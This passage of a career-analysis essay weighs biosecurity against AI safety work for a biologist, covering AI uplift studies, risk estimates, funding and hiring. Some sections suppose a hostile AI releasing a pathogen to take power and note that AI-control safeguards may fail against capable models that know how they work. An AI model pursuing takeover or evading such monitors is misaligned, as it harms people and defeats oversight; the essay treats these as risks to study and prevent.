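AI makes a much larger difference to work done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. But they still got most answers wrong, since accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, as the blog post *Novice Uplift?* notes. The models alone often did better than novices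 using them, which suggests that the novices were using them badly and could improve with practice.

Reflection ran a smaller trial in which 20 people without scientific training had five hours to write a plan for making a dangerous virus. Ten used Reflection's model Beam, and ten used a rival open-weight model, Kimi K3. Seventeen of the 20 scored zero. The *Beam Model Technical Report* concludes that neither model gives novices material help, but everyone in the trial used AI, so the trial can't show how much the models add to what novices could do with the internet alone. The trial also didn't include any laboratory work.

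Automation could eventually make a user's laboratory skill less important. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into experiments and coordinate the machines that carry them out. People still built and stocked the laboratory and dealt with some breakdowns, and the demonstrations didn't involve living cells. Turner says the work doesn't show that novices could do anything dangerous with such a system.

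### Why trained people may gain more

Moulange also worries that AI could help actors with far more skill than a novice, and that even the Russian state could use it to build something worse than any pathogen seen so far. He knows of scientists, especially PhD students, who find AI transformational in their research because they can ask a chatbot when an experiment fails instead of waiting a month to see their professor. Those students already have training, equipment and a specific problem to solve.

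In their report on the laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues suggest this difference arises because experts can ask precise questions, recognise wrong answers and fit good suggestions into work they already understand, while novices often can't tell that an answer is wrong. Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer were also more worried about sophisticated actors than about novices.

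A small relative gain for an expert can matter more than a large one for a novice. Suppose AI raises a novice's chance of making a dangerous pathogen from 1 in a million to 10 in a million, and a trained virologist's from 1% to 2%. The novice's chance rises tenfold while the virologist's only doubles, but the virologist's increase is about 1,100 times as large in percentage points. AI would therefore add more risk through novices than through virologists only if more than about 1,100 times as many novices tried.

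The counterargument is that experts already know much of what AI could tell them, and very few of them want to hurt anyone. The United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and medicine each year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. For extinction risk, though, skilled actors probably matter more than novices. A novice who succeeds with AI's help will most likely copy a known pathogen, whereas a pathogen that could kill nearly everyone would probably have to be new.

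### How much the risk might rise

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* is the largest study of expert opinion on this question. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how particular AI abilities and safeguards would change that chance. The median expert's estimate was 0.3% per year, rising to 1.5% if AI gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. At these annual rates, the chance of at least one such epidemic over ten years would rise from about 3% to about 14%.

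The best model of early 2025 had already matched the teams, according to Moulange's figures. That met one of the conditions, but the laboratory trial then gave a reason for doubt. Most forecasters in Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* slightly lowered their estimates after seeing the result. They also said that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the chance of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high. Their estimate implies that even a large improvement in novices' laboratory success would have a limited effect on the risk, presumably because an attacker also needs a motive, materials and a way to avoid the police.

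*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* models attacks by lone individuals. It assumes that AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who could make a fairly complex virus by ten percentage points and helps them plan an attack. Under these assumptions, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, which adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year. Those figures imply roughly 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, far fewer than would cause human extinction.

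Neither study gives a figure for R_bio. If AI made attacks of every size five times as common, the power-law estimate for terrorism would rise from 0.014% to 0.07% per century. With an AI risk of 10%, the break-even ratio would fall from about 700 to about 140, which still strongly favours AI safety. Extinction risk would rise by less than a factor of five if AI mainly helped novices copy known viruses, but the increase could be far larger if it mainly helped experts design new ones.

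AI companies have responded to the same uncertainty by adding safeguards before they have proof of danger. In December 2025 OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm. In February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 under AI Safety Level 3, a tier of its safety rules that requires stronger protections. Anthropic didn't think the model needed the next tier, which it had not yet fully defined, but said it was unsure how test results translate into real-world help for an attacker.

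Reflection rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited". Reflection's test is whether a model materially adds to the danger from comparable open-weight models that are already available. Each release in a series could pass such a test while the total danger grew, because the models used for comparison would also become slightly more capable each time.

Safeguards also vary widely between models. In one test, the model Beam refused 64.6% of high-risk biology requests, while ten of the other 12 models refused fewer than 36%. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from models that had safeguards.

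### Whose risk is an AI-assisted pandemic?

A pandemic that somebody causes with AI's help could count as a biological risk or as an AI risk. If a hostile AI system itself released the pathogen, most people would call that an AI catastrophe. Semafor's *AI bioterrorism risk on the rise, warns leading scientist* mentions concern about "AI causing human extinction, perhaps via bioengineered pandemics", a phrase that could cover both cases. Carlsmith's estimate includes pandemics that a misaligned AI system uses to take power, but not those that people cause using an AI system that follows their instructions.

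The choice can change the break-even ratio several times over. Suppose the probabilities of four separate catastrophes are:

- 8% for an AI takeover that involves no pathogen
- 2% for a takeover in which a hostile AI system releases a pathogen
- 2% for a pandemic that people cause with AI's help
- 1% for a pandemic in which AI plays no part

The total is 13% however she labels them, but the ratio depends on where she puts the two middle cases.

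| Where the two middle cases go | AI risk | Biological risk | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile AI under AI, human misuse under biology | 10% | 3% | 3.3 |
| Both under AI | 12% | 1% | 12 |
| Both under biology | 8% | 5% | 1.6 |
| Both under each heading | 12% | 5% | 2.4 |

The ratio ranges from 1.6 to 12 even though the probabilities stay the same. This variation causes no error as long as f covers the same cases as R. Errors arise from taking an AI risk from one source and a biological risk from another without checking what each includes, or from omitting a case because each source excludes it as part of the other risk.

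When a biologist compares the two careers, it can be correct to count a pandemic that AI helps cause as both an AI risk and a pandemic risk, since either an AI safety worker or a biosecurity worker might prevent it. If she added the two risks to find the total, she would be counting that pandemic twice.

A safer method is to ignore the labels and estimate how much each career reduces the risk from each case. If a biosecurity career removes 10 millionths of the risk from both kinds of human-caused pandemic and 2 millionths of the risk from a hostile AI system's pathogen, it lowers the total risk by 0.34 millionths. If an AI safety career removes 2 millionths of the risk from both kinds of takeover and 1 millionth of the risk from AI-assisted misuse, it lowers the total by 0.22 millionths. Moving a case from one heading to the other would not change which career ranks higher, though different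 guesses easily could.

### Biodefence against a hostile AI

Some biosecurity work could also reduce the risk of an AI takeover. A hostile AI system might use a pathogen to remove human opposition, because one release can reach people far away. Good masks, clean indoor air and early detection would make such an attack less likely to work, whether a person or an AI system designed the pathogen.

An AI system that expected a pathogen to fail could choose another method, which limits how much biosecurity reduces the risk from AI. In the example above, suppose better defences would stop a quarter of the pandemics in every category, but a hostile AI system would find another route to power half the time. The defences would prevent 0.75 percentage points of risk from human-caused pandemics and 0.25 points from the hostile AI system. Protection against AI would increase the defences' value by a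 third.

Even a defence that only delayed the AI system could help by giving people more time to discover its aims. But biodefence does nothing against a takeover through hacking, persuasion or control of weapons. A biologist who shares Soares's fear of microscopic machines should also expect less from biodefence, because a detector that looks for genetic material might miss a machine that has none.

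### A rise followed by a fall

AI could make pandemics more dangerous at first and less dangerous later. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) argues that this would happen even if every AI model refused to help with weapons. The essay claims that nobody today knows enough biology to make a pathogen that would kill everyone. AI will speed up science in general, and it seems impossible to advance biology without advancing the knowledge needed to make such a pathogen. If AI packed a century of progress into ten years, a capability that might otherwise arrive in 2126 could arrive by 2036, leaving governments much less time to prepare.

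The risk of a pandemic would fall once AI was powerful enough to stop dangerous research or defeat any outbreak. According to the essay, this would require AI to have nearly complete control over science. A very quick transition to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) would therefore make the period of biological danger shortest, but it would also leave the least time to make that AI safe. Futures with a low biological risk would thus tend to have a high risk of AI takeover, and vice versa.

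One commenter objects that the essay assumes AI will speed up biological research but not the means of managing it. The commenter draws a comparison with computer security, where defenders can find and repair weaknesses first if they get a powerful AI model slightly earlier than attackers. A second commenter doubts that biology will work the same way, because repairing software is much easier than protecting every living thing. This commenter also thinks some governments could have built a world-ending pathogen decades ago. A third suggests steering AI towards monitoring and defence, which might gain a lot of time.

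The essay is convincing about the rise in risk but less so about the fall. It says that the balance between attack and defence is irrelevant because the ability to build such a pathogen will rise from zero. But R_bio depends on how far that ability rises and on whether the response fails. If Snyder-Beattie is right about masks and air disinfection, people could greatly lower the risk without giving AI control over all of science.

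### Short and long timelines

The value of biosecurity work depends partly on how long the dangerous period lasts. Suppose the yearly risk of a biological existential catastrophe is 0.02% now, 0.1% once AI makes pathogens easier to build, and 0.002% after people have powerful AI under control. The fivefold rise uses the factor from the survey of experts, and the other figures are invented. The table covers a biologist's 40-year career.

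| | Short timeline | Long timeline |
|---|---|---|
| Years before AI raises the risk | 2 | 10 |
| Years of raised risk | 5 | 25 |
| Years of low risk afterwards | 33 | 5 |
| **Biological risk over 40 years** | **0.61%** | **2.71%** |
| Risk that remains after year 3 | 0.47% | 2.65% |
| Risk that remains after year 6 | 0.17% | 2.59% |

If the AI risk is 10% on both timelines, the break-even ratio is about 17 on the short timeline and 3.7 on the long one. The gap would be wider if faster progress also made a takeover more likely. Short timelines therefore weaken the case for spending a whole career in biosecurity, even though they make the next few years more dangerous.

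The timelines also change which biosecurity work is worth doing. A project that takes six years to have any effect comes too late for almost three-quarters of the risk on the short timeline, compared with less than 5% on the long one. Buying existing masks or getting DNA companies to screen their orders could help within a few years, but a new type of vaccine might take much longer.

Even if a biologist thinks the short timeline is more likely, the slower project can have the higher expected value. Suppose a six-year project would remove twice as large a fraction of the remaining risk as a three-year project. The three-year project is better on the short timeline, and the six-year project is better on the long one. But so much more of the risk lies on the long timeline that the three-year project has the higher expected value only if she is more than about 95% sure that the timeline is short.

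The low risk at the end depends on people keeping control of AI. AI safety work that makes this more likely also lowers the later risk of pandemics, a benefit that R_AI alone doesn't show. But work that slows AI could extend the dangerous period. In this example, a five-year delay adds about 0.5 percentage points to the biological risk if the delay comes while that risk is high, but only about 0.1 points if it comes before AI has made pathogens easier to build.

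## What one more worker changes in each field

Each new worker usually adds less as a field grows, because the people who join early tend to take the easiest and most promising projects.

### The logarithmic rule

A common model assumes that every doubling of the workforce removes the same share of the risk. Growing from 100 workers to 200 then does as much good as growing from 1,000 to 2,000. In mathematical terms, progress rises with the logarithm of the number of workers, N:

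progress = k × ln(N)

The constant k measures tractability, since a doubling removes k × ln(2), or about 0.69k, of the risk. One more worker adds about k / N, so the ratio of the two fractional reductions is

f_bio / f_AI = (k_bio / k_AI) × (N_AI / N_bio)

About 1,100 people worked full-time at AI safety organisations in September 2025, roughly 600 of them on technical research and 500 on policy, governance and advocacy. About 160 people work full-time on biological threats to humanity's existence, according to *If you're agentic, work in biosecurity*, a 2026 forum post by a staff member at the Centre for Effective Altruism.

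If doubling either workforce removed 10% of the risk it works on, k would be about 0.144. One more person would then remove 0.013% of the AI risk (0.144 / 1,100) or 0.09% of the biological risk (0.144 / 160), so the biosecurity worker's share would be 6.9 times as large. The 10% is invented and probably too high, because it implies that one AI safety worker removes about 1 part in 7,600 of the risk, far more than the published estimates of 1 in 100,000 or less. A lower figure would reduce both shares by the same proportion and leave the ratio at 6.9.

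That ratio lies between the two corrected break-even ratios from earlier. It is higher than the 3.2 from Ord's estimates, so a biologist who accepts those estimates should choose biosecurity if she is equally productive in both fields and the two problems are equally tractable. It is well below the 16.3 from the midpoints of Cotra's ranges.

The headcounts are rough. The AI safety figure leaves out many academics, and others whose employers don't describe themselves as AI safety organisations. If the true number were 2,000, the ratio would be 12.5. The biosecurity figure leaves out people who spend only part of their time on extreme risks, and counting them would lower the ratio. Snyder-Beattie told Wiblin in an August 2025 interview that fewer than 100 people worked full-time on strategies that would cover the worst cases. The difference between his figure and the later 160 may reflect growth,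 a different definition or both.

Growth also matters to anyone who needs time to retrain. Technical AI safety staff has grown by about 21% a year. If the whole field grew at that rate while a biologist spent three years retraining, she would join about 1,950 people instead of 1,100, and her contribution under the rule would be 44% smaller. Biosecurity is growing too, but she might be able to start there sooner.

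### Which field is more neglected?

80,000 Hours calls AI safety the more neglected field, but in October 2025 Ajeya Cotra wrote that biosecurity was "a lot more neglected right now". They disagree mostly because they are counting different things.

80,000 Hours compares AI safety with public health and biosecurity as a whole. Defined that broadly, the field is very well funded. American spending on biodefence rose from an estimated $17 billion in 2019 to $27 billion in 2026, and a 2024 estimate put worldwide spending on preventing and limiting outbreaks at around $130 billion a year. Cotra doesn't define the field she has in mind, but her examples are pathogen detection, stockpiles of protective equipment and sterilisation technology, all aimed at the worst pandemics. 80,000 Hours agrees that work on such pandemics is especially neglected.

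*How well funded is biosecurity philanthropy* also puts the total at $130 billion and shows that little of it is aimed at extreme risks. Foundations and other private donors give about $1 billion of the total, and about 4% of their money, or $40 million, goes to priorities for extreme risks. The rest mostly pays for vaccines, disease surveillance and research on how pathogens cause illness. The writer spent no more than 40 hours on the estimate and thinks the figures are probably within a factor of two or three. A commenter caught a serious error in the original version, which treated a five-year US budget request as one year's spending and so put the US share of government biosecurity spending at 90% instead of about 25%.

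The $40 million is plausible because the largest funder of this work, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), gave a similar amount that year. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports biosecurity grants of $30 million in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million so far in 2026. Over the same period, the funder's commitments to technical AI safety, security and building up the field rose from $168 million to $351 million, and it expects them to pass $1 billion this year.

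In his profile for 80,000 Hours, Gregory Lewis sought a figure between the broad and narrow counts. He starts from spending of several billion dollars a year and adjusts it for how useful the work is against global catastrophic biological risks. This gives about $1 billion a year, most of it from programmes that have other aims but help incidentally. The estimate is now several years old.

The table's last column applies the logarithmic rule to money. A figure above 1 means an extra dollar does more in biosecurity, if the two problems are equally tractable.

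| What counts as biosecurity | Biosecurity | AI safety grants from Coefficient Giving | AI safety ÷ biosecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's grants, 2024 | $30 million | $168 million | 5.6 |
| Coefficient Giving's grants, 2025 | $65 million | $351 million | 5.4 |
| Lewis's adjusted total | $1 billion | $351 million (2025) | 0.35 |
| American biodefence, 2026 | $27 billion | $1 billion | 0.04 |
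| All spending on outbreaks, 2024 | $130 billion | $168 million | 0.001 |

The AI safety column leaves out other donors, governments and the AI companies' own spending, so the last three ratios are too low. They are also misleading because tractability depends on how the field is defined. Doubling a $130 billion field means spending another $130 billion a year, which could remove far more risk than another $65 million would. Assuming the same k for both would make an extra dollar in biosecurity look nearly 800 times less useful than one in AI safety.

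The narrow count leaves out hospitals, vaccine factories and ordinary disease surveillance, which already provide some protection against an engineered pandemic and may already have achieved some of the easiest gains. Lewis's figure accounts for this. If it still holds, biosecurity was about a third as neglected as AI safety in 2025, but the two will be about equally neglected in 2026 because AI safety funding has grown so fast.

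For an individual, the relevant number of existing workers depends on the job. A biologist who develops influenza vaccines joins a crowded field that drug companies and governments already fund heavily. If she works on policy to stop anyone from making mirror bacteria, she joins about ten full-time colleagues worldwide. Both jobs are in biosecurity, but 80,000 Hours' description fits the vaccine job and Cotra's fits the policy job.

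### Cotra's case for switching

Cotra thinks AI is the most important problem by a wide margin, but that many of the generalists who work on it for that reason should move to biosecurity, because fewer people work on biosecurity and it has plenty of straightforward projects left to do. She expects those projects to take "a big bite out of the problem". She says such work is much harder to find in AI, especially outside technical safety research.

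She thinks the move would particularly suit people who can't tell whether their AI work is important or even does more good than harm. It would also suit people who want technical problems with quick feedback but aren't a good fit for machine-learning research and don't want to work mainly on communications and politics. She mentions mechanical engineering, materials science and physics as useful backgrounds. Biology also helps, though less than people assume.

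Cotra's estimates can be used to calculate how good those projects need to be. The break-even ratio is 16.3 and the headcounts contribute a factor of 6.9, so k would have to be about 2.4 times as high in biosecurity as in AI safety. Across her ranges, the required multiple runs from 1.2 (20% for AI and 3% for biology) to about 6 (30% and 1%). Cotra doesn't do this calculation herself, and she says that biology is not her specialty and that she relies partly on others for the size of the risk. But a factor of 2.4 would be plausible if biosecurity really has a list of projects ready to start and AI safety mostly doesn't.

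Eli Lifland, who forecasts AI timelines, questioned the comparison, asking whether the 1–3% for biology included disasters that AI helps to cause and whether it allowed for superintelligence arriving soon. Cotra replied that the figure came largely from her colleague Snyder-Beattie, whose timelines are about as short as hers and who had taken them into account. She guessed that it covers people who use AI to make a pathogen and then release it, deliberately or by accident, but not a misaligned AI that uses a pathogen to take over. Since biodefence would also help against such a takeover, she thought the comparison favoured AI, but only slightly, because pathogens are only one route to a takeover.

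Lifland also objected that extinction probabilities leave out much of what makes AI important. People can also work on making a future with AI go very well, preventing suffering on a vast scale, or stopping a small group from using AI to seize power. As a general rule of thumb, he suggested working on whatever will do most to determine the future, especially if it may arrive soon.

Cotra accepted that someone who cares about those problems and is well suited to them has a much stronger reason to stay in AI than most people do. But she said the great majority of generalists in AI work on takeover and ordinary misuse, which she thinks can fairly be compared with pandemics.

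Her answer works well for someone whose actual alternative is a job on takeover or misuse. It doesn't fully meet the rule of thumb, because preventing a pandemic has lasting value only if people also keep control of AI. The earlier correction for the other catastrophe captures part of this dependence. A biologist who thinks the remaining part is large should give the AI catastrophe a larger V, which raises the break-even ratio.

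Snyder-Beattie gives similar reasons for choosing biosecurity. He told Wiblin that the work is very tractable and extremely neglected, and that AI risk is at most ten times as important. If the chance of extinction from AI is 30%, as in his example, the last claim holds only at the top of his 1–3% range for biological risks. At the bottom, AI is 30 times as likely to cause extinction, and biosecurity's tractability and neglectedness have to make up the difference.

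### The four-pillar plan

*The Four Pillars* (2025), a plan that Snyder-Beattie's team published in the same week, is the best test of Cotra's claim about waiting projects. It starts from the premise that nobody can list every pathogen an attacker might design. But every pathogen has to get into the body, and one that could cause a catastrophe has to spread widely. Defences that exploit those two facts should work against threats nobody has thought of.

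| Pillar | Target for the end of 2027 | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Protective equipment | Respirators that can reach 30 million American workers within 24 hours | Under $500 million |
| "Biohardening" of buildings | A guide that lets ordinary people make a building's air 1,000 to 100,000 times cleaner within two weeks | $5–10 million a year |
| Detection | Recognition of any new pathogen at least a month before most of the world would have caught it | Under about $100 million a year |
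| Medical countermeasures | Drugs and vaccines developed after the pathogen appears | No estimate |

The team estimates that the first three pillars would cost less than $1 billion in total. These pillars would give scientists time to develop the medical countermeasures.

Protective equipment comes first because the lungs are the hardest route into the body to defend. If an infected person wears an elastomeric respirator that also filters exhaled air, and a healthy person nearby wears another, each lets through about 1% of particles, so only about 1 in 10,000 get through both. Between 12 and 45 million Americans would have to leave home to keep power, water and hospitals running while everyone else sheltered. Buying 30 million respirators for $500 million would require a price of about $17 each, below the current $20–80. Some overseas manufacturers already claim to make them for less than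 $5.

People have to take their masks off to eat and sleep. If a disease spreads only from person to person, they can do this safely by staying apart. Mirror bacteria might be in the dust and soil, so people would need clean rooms at home. Suggestions include filters improvised from household insulation, furnace fans to keep indoor air pressure above outdoor pressure, and germ-killing glycol vapour. This is the most speculative part of the plan, and its small budget is mainly for testing whether the ideas work.

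Detection work aims to catch a pathogen that spreads silently and causes severe illness only years later, like an airborne version of HIV. If infections double every three days, they grow about 1,000-fold in a month. Getting a month's warning before nearly everyone is infected therefore means noticing the pathogen when about 0.1% of people have caught it. Staff on a wastewater programme can check its performance against that figure.

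According to 80,000 Hours, the nonprofit Blueprint Biosecurity calculated that stockpiling respirators for essential workers worldwide and maintaining the stockpile for 20 years would cost about $50 billion. The plan would cost far more if it covered everybody. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Snyder-Beattie suggests that a donor could protect Norway for about $50 million.

Wiblin says in the same interview that the team thinks the plan could cut the worst biological risks by at least half. *If you're agentic, work in biosecurity* repeats an estimate that similar measures could remove almost 95% of the risk. Neither figure comes with a calculation, and both come from people recruiting for the field. The plan also assumes that terrified people would wear the respirators correctly for months, and that governments or donors would deliver them to the right homes in time. Snyder-Beattie has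 thought harder about these problems than most critics, but a reader could reasonably lower his team's figure to 20% or 30%.

Even the team's figure doesn't settle the choice in favor of biosecurity. At a break-even ratio of 16.3, a billion dollars spent on AI safety would have to remove about 3% of the AI risk to do as much good as a billion that halves the biological risk. At Ord's ratio of 3.2, it would have to remove about 16%. Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit more than a billion dollars to AI safety this year, and nobody can say how much of the AI risk, if any, that will remove.

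### Can AI safety measure its progress as well?

Some biosecurity work has outputs that are easy to check, such as whether a respirator filters 99% of particles and how many respirators are in a warehouse. Some AI safety projects have equally concrete outputs. Coefficient Giving recently recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks the abilities of AI systems, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. Redwood works on AI control, which means limiting the harm that an AI system could do even if its aims were bad. Researchers in AI control can instruct a model to sabotage a task and measure how often their safeguards catch the sabotage.

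It is harder to estimate how much such a result reduces the risk itself. A safeguard that catches 99% of sabotage by today's models might catch far less from a more capable model that has information about how the safeguard works. A virus can't use such information to get past a mask, so a filtration test done this year will still be informative in ten years. The biggest investments in AI safety also go to research whose results nobody can predict. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that aims to expand rigorous alignment research.

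Biosecurity has the same difficulty to a lesser degree. Nobody can measure how much a stockpile lowers the chance of extinction, because that depends on what an attacker would do and whether society would keep functioning. But people can check whether the equipment exists and works, which makes it easier for a biologist to notice after two years that her project is failing, and to leave it. This doesn't show that k is higher in biosecurity, because how well a project can be measured doesn't determine how much it matters.

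### Replaceability

The logarithmic rule assumes that a newcomer raises N by one. If an organisation has one vacancy and would fill it anyway, hiring the biologist doesn't change N. Her direct contribution is then only the difference between her work and the runner-up's. If the runner-up would have been 90% as productive, the biologist adds 10% of a worker, plus whatever good the runner-up does elsewhere.

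Who would otherwise fill each post can reverse the comparison. Suppose the biosecurity post has a strong runner-up who would do nothing useful if not hired, so the biologist would add only 10% of a worker there, while the AI safety post would otherwise stay empty. Biosecurity's advantage then falls from 6.9 to 0.69, below any of the break-even ratios so far. If instead the AI safety post had the strong runner-up and the biosecurity post would otherwise stay empty, the advantage would rise to 69, enough for biosecurity to win even at Cotra's most unfavourable ratio of about 42.

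Evidence on competition for jobs is limited. In 2025 the 80,000 Hours job board had 287 biosecurity postings, sorted by required experience.

| Experience | Postings |
|---|---|
| Entry level | 32 |
| Entry level or junior | 12 |
| Junior (1–4 years) | 69 |
| Junior or mid-career | 31 |
| Mid-career (5–9 years) | 73 |
| Mid-career or senior | 20 |
| Senior (10 years or more) | 40 |
| Several levels | 10 |

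About half of the jobs were open to people with four years' experience or less, so employers don't seem to be looking only for senior people. But the labels show only who may apply. Some junior jobs require a master's degree or a PhD and also attract senior candidates, and some entry-level listings are part-time projects or forms for registering interest. One recent job seeker thought a young person without a PhD could compete for at most five to ten of the entry-level jobs open at any time. The board must also list many jobs outside the field of extreme risks, since that field has only about 160 people and would hardly advertise 287 jobs in a year.

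People in biosecurity say that technical jobs in the field get 50 or more qualified applicants per opening. This is unconfirmed hearsay, and even if true, it could exaggerate the competition. If 100 people each applied for 25 of the same 50 jobs, each job would get an average of 50 applicants, even though there were only two people per job.

In AI safety, the most direct evidence is Coefficient Giving's statement that both fields have more promising projects than people to work on them, and that the organisations it funds are hiring. It doesn't say how many people apply for each post. The growth in staff shows that AI safety organisations have absorbed newcomers, but a field can grow by 21% a year and still turn most applicants away. A funder also has a reason to encourage applications even if most will be rejected, because it loses little from each rejection and could gain an excellent hire.

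### A shortage of founders

A field can have many applicants and still be short of people, because applicants need someone to have created a post, raised the money and set up a team. Much of the four-pillar plan had no such person when Snyder-Beattie described it. He told Wiblin that a shocking number of critical projects had nobody, or only a handful of people, working on them full-time. One vacancy was for a chief executive to run the respirator effort, including manufacturing and distribution.

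Money is less of an obstacle than it was. *Coefficient Giving is seeking proposals for biosecurity projects* (cwbakerlee, April 2026) invited applications that began with a form of no more than 500 words. The same programme separately funds individuals who want to move into biosecurity but have no project of their own. *If you're agentic, work in biosecurity* names people as the main constraint, and asks for founders and for people with experience in logistics, operations and government. It also concedes that the community is set up mainly for mid-career and senior professionals, and says that a lack of mentors is the biggest limit on research programmes for newcomers. A junior biologist may therefore find nobody to train her, even though the field badly needs people.

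AI safety is short of founders too. Coefficient Giving has launched Project Tailwind to find and fund people who could start ambitious AI safety organisations, and thinks many employees of leading AI companies would do more good by founding one. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved an initial $10 million to help him set up an institute. Cotra's point about neglected projects is probably weaker than it was in October 2025, now that both fields have several times as much money and are competing for the same entrepreneurial people.

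A founder can add more to a field than a single worker can. If a biologist starts a group and hires eight people from outside biosecurity, she raises N from 160 to 169, and the logarithmic rule gives the group almost nine times the effect of one person joining alone. She can't claim all of that effect, since the eight might have joined another group later. If she hires them from existing biosecurity teams, N rises by only one, and she may weaken those teams. New groups also fail, and one that handles dangerous knowledge carelessly could do more harm than an ordinary employee would.

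The headcount figure of 6.9 is therefore too low for a biologist who could start a useful project that nobody else would. It is too high for one who would only apply for advertised laboratory posts, if the story of 50 applicants is roughly right and AI safety posts are easier to get. She can find out which description fits her better by asking employers in both fields how close their second choice was to the person they hired in the last few hiring rounds, and what they would have done if that person had said no.

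## What a biologist brings to each field

Headcounts and vacancies give an estimate of f for a typical newcomer, but two biologists who agree about every probability can still be right to choose different fields. A virologist who has never written a program would lose far more by moving to AI safety than a protein modeller who programs every day. To estimate her own f, a biologist needs to know her personal fit in each field and sometimes her comparative advantage too. Personal fit and comparative advantage can favour different fields.

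### Comparative advantage and personal fit

Suppose an experienced computational biologist and a recent biology graduate are the only candidates for two jobs, one in biosecurity and one in AI safety. The table shows how much good each candidate would do in each job, in invented units that account for the size of the risks.

| | Biosecurity post | AI safety post |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced biologist | 6 | 10 |
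| Graduate | 2 | 5 |

The experienced biologist is better at both jobs, and both people would do more good in AI safety than in biosecurity. The graduate would give up 3 units by taking the biosecurity post instead of the AI safety post, whereas the experienced biologist would give up 4. The graduate therefore has a comparative advantage in biosecurity, although it is her weaker field and the experienced biologist is three times as good at it. The total is 12 if the graduate takes the biosecurity post and the experienced biologist takes the AI safety post, and 11 if they swap.

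Her personal fit favours the other field. She would be half as productive as her rival in AI safety but only a third as productive in biosecurity. This example is based on one in 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?*, which also finds that the best allocation can put someone in a job that suits them less.

In this example, each post takes one whole person and both columns measure the same good, so the better allocation is the one with the higher total. Economics textbooks compare ratios instead. By that test, the experienced biologist should take the biosecurity post, because she gives up about 1.7 units of AI safety for each unit of biosecurity, while the graduate gives up 2.5. Ratios are the right test when people can split their time and a group needs a certain amount of each product.

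Comparative advantage should decide the graduate's choice only if other people respond to it. If the experienced biologist has already accepted the biosecurity post and won't move, the graduate should take the AI safety post and do 5 units of good. If there were two equally useful AI safety posts, both people should go into AI safety, for a total of 15. In both cases the graduate needs to compare only what she would add in each field.

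A small group whose members know one another can allocate jobs by comparative advantage. 80,000 Hours did this when Benjamin Todd and his colleague Matt were each deciding whether to run the organisation or take a well-paid job and fund it. Based on his own abilities alone, Todd might have done more good by earning money, but Matt could earn more and would have been a worse chief executive, so Todd ran the organisation.

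Most applicants know little about their rivals. *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you're best at*, a forum post about hiring at the Centre for Effective Altruism, describes people who don't apply for a job there because they are better at their present one. The post advises applying anyway, since only the employer can see all the candidates. A biologist who stays out of AI safety because "the programmers will be better" makes the same mistake if she hasn't checked who applies.

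*Comparative advantage in the talent market* (D_M_x, 2018) extends the idea from jobs to whole causes, arguing that people should put personal fit first even if this means working on a problem they don't consider a top priority. The post compares this with donors in different countries who swap donations so that both get tax relief. Similarly, a biologist who worries mostly about AI could work on pandemics while an engineer who worries mostly about pandemics works on AI. This is a good trade if such an engineer exists and would otherwise have gone into biosecurity. A biologist who has no reason to expect an engineer to switch in return should rely on her own estimate of R × f for each career.

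### What biological training is worth

Biosecurity needs fewer biologists than people might expect. Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that people can contribute without a strong technical background in biology, though the opposite is a common misconception. Half of his team had no biology background, and he studied economics himself. He pointed out that nobody needs a physics degree to help prevent nuclear war. The respirator project was looking for people in manufacturing, product design and communications.

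80,000 Hours also thinks biosecurity has a greater shortage of founders and operations staff than AI safety does, because many of biosecurity's best ideas are ready for mass production and need someone to raise money and deal with regulators. A biologist therefore shouldn't assume her degree makes her a strong candidate, though this comparison between fields doesn't show that founders are scarcer than biologists within biosecurity. The value of her training depends a great deal on its type.

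A **virologist** has the most specialised knowledge and probably the widest gap between her two options. She is well suited to work on vaccines and antiviral drugs, the part of the four-pillar plan where Snyder-Beattie agreed that specialist knowledge would help. She can also judge which experiments are dangerous, which a policy team may be unable to do on its own. Very little of this helps with training an AI system to pursue the right aims.

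A **wet-lab molecular biologist**, who works at the bench with cells, DNA and proteins, has skills that detection projects use directly. The team behind the early-warning system that Snyder-Beattie described had 10 to 12 people in August 2025 and expected to hire more people with laboratory or bioinformatics experience. In AI safety, her main asset is knowing what goes wrong in real experiments, because someone has to notice when a chatbot's advice sounds expert but would fail at the bench, and a programmer usually can't.

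A **computational biologist** has the training that transfers most easily to either field. She can search sequencing data for signs of an outbreak, and she already knows much of the programming and statistics that technical AI safety requires. Because she would be good at both jobs, her f_bio / f_AI is probably closer than a virologist's to that of a typical newcomer. Her choice therefore depends more on the size of the two risks and the number of people already working on each.

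A **public-health or policy specialist** can move between the fields fairly easily because, as 80,000 Hours notes, policy jobs often cover several issues and let people hedge between them. Her citizenship may restrict her more than her degree does, since governments are wary of giving security-related work to foreigners. Medical training can also be valuable because it is rare. Gregory Lewis, who later wrote the 80,000 Hours profile of biological risk, had qualified as a doctor before deciding that he could do more good outside clinical work. He moved into biological risk partly because few other researchers in his community had medical training or his connections to public health.

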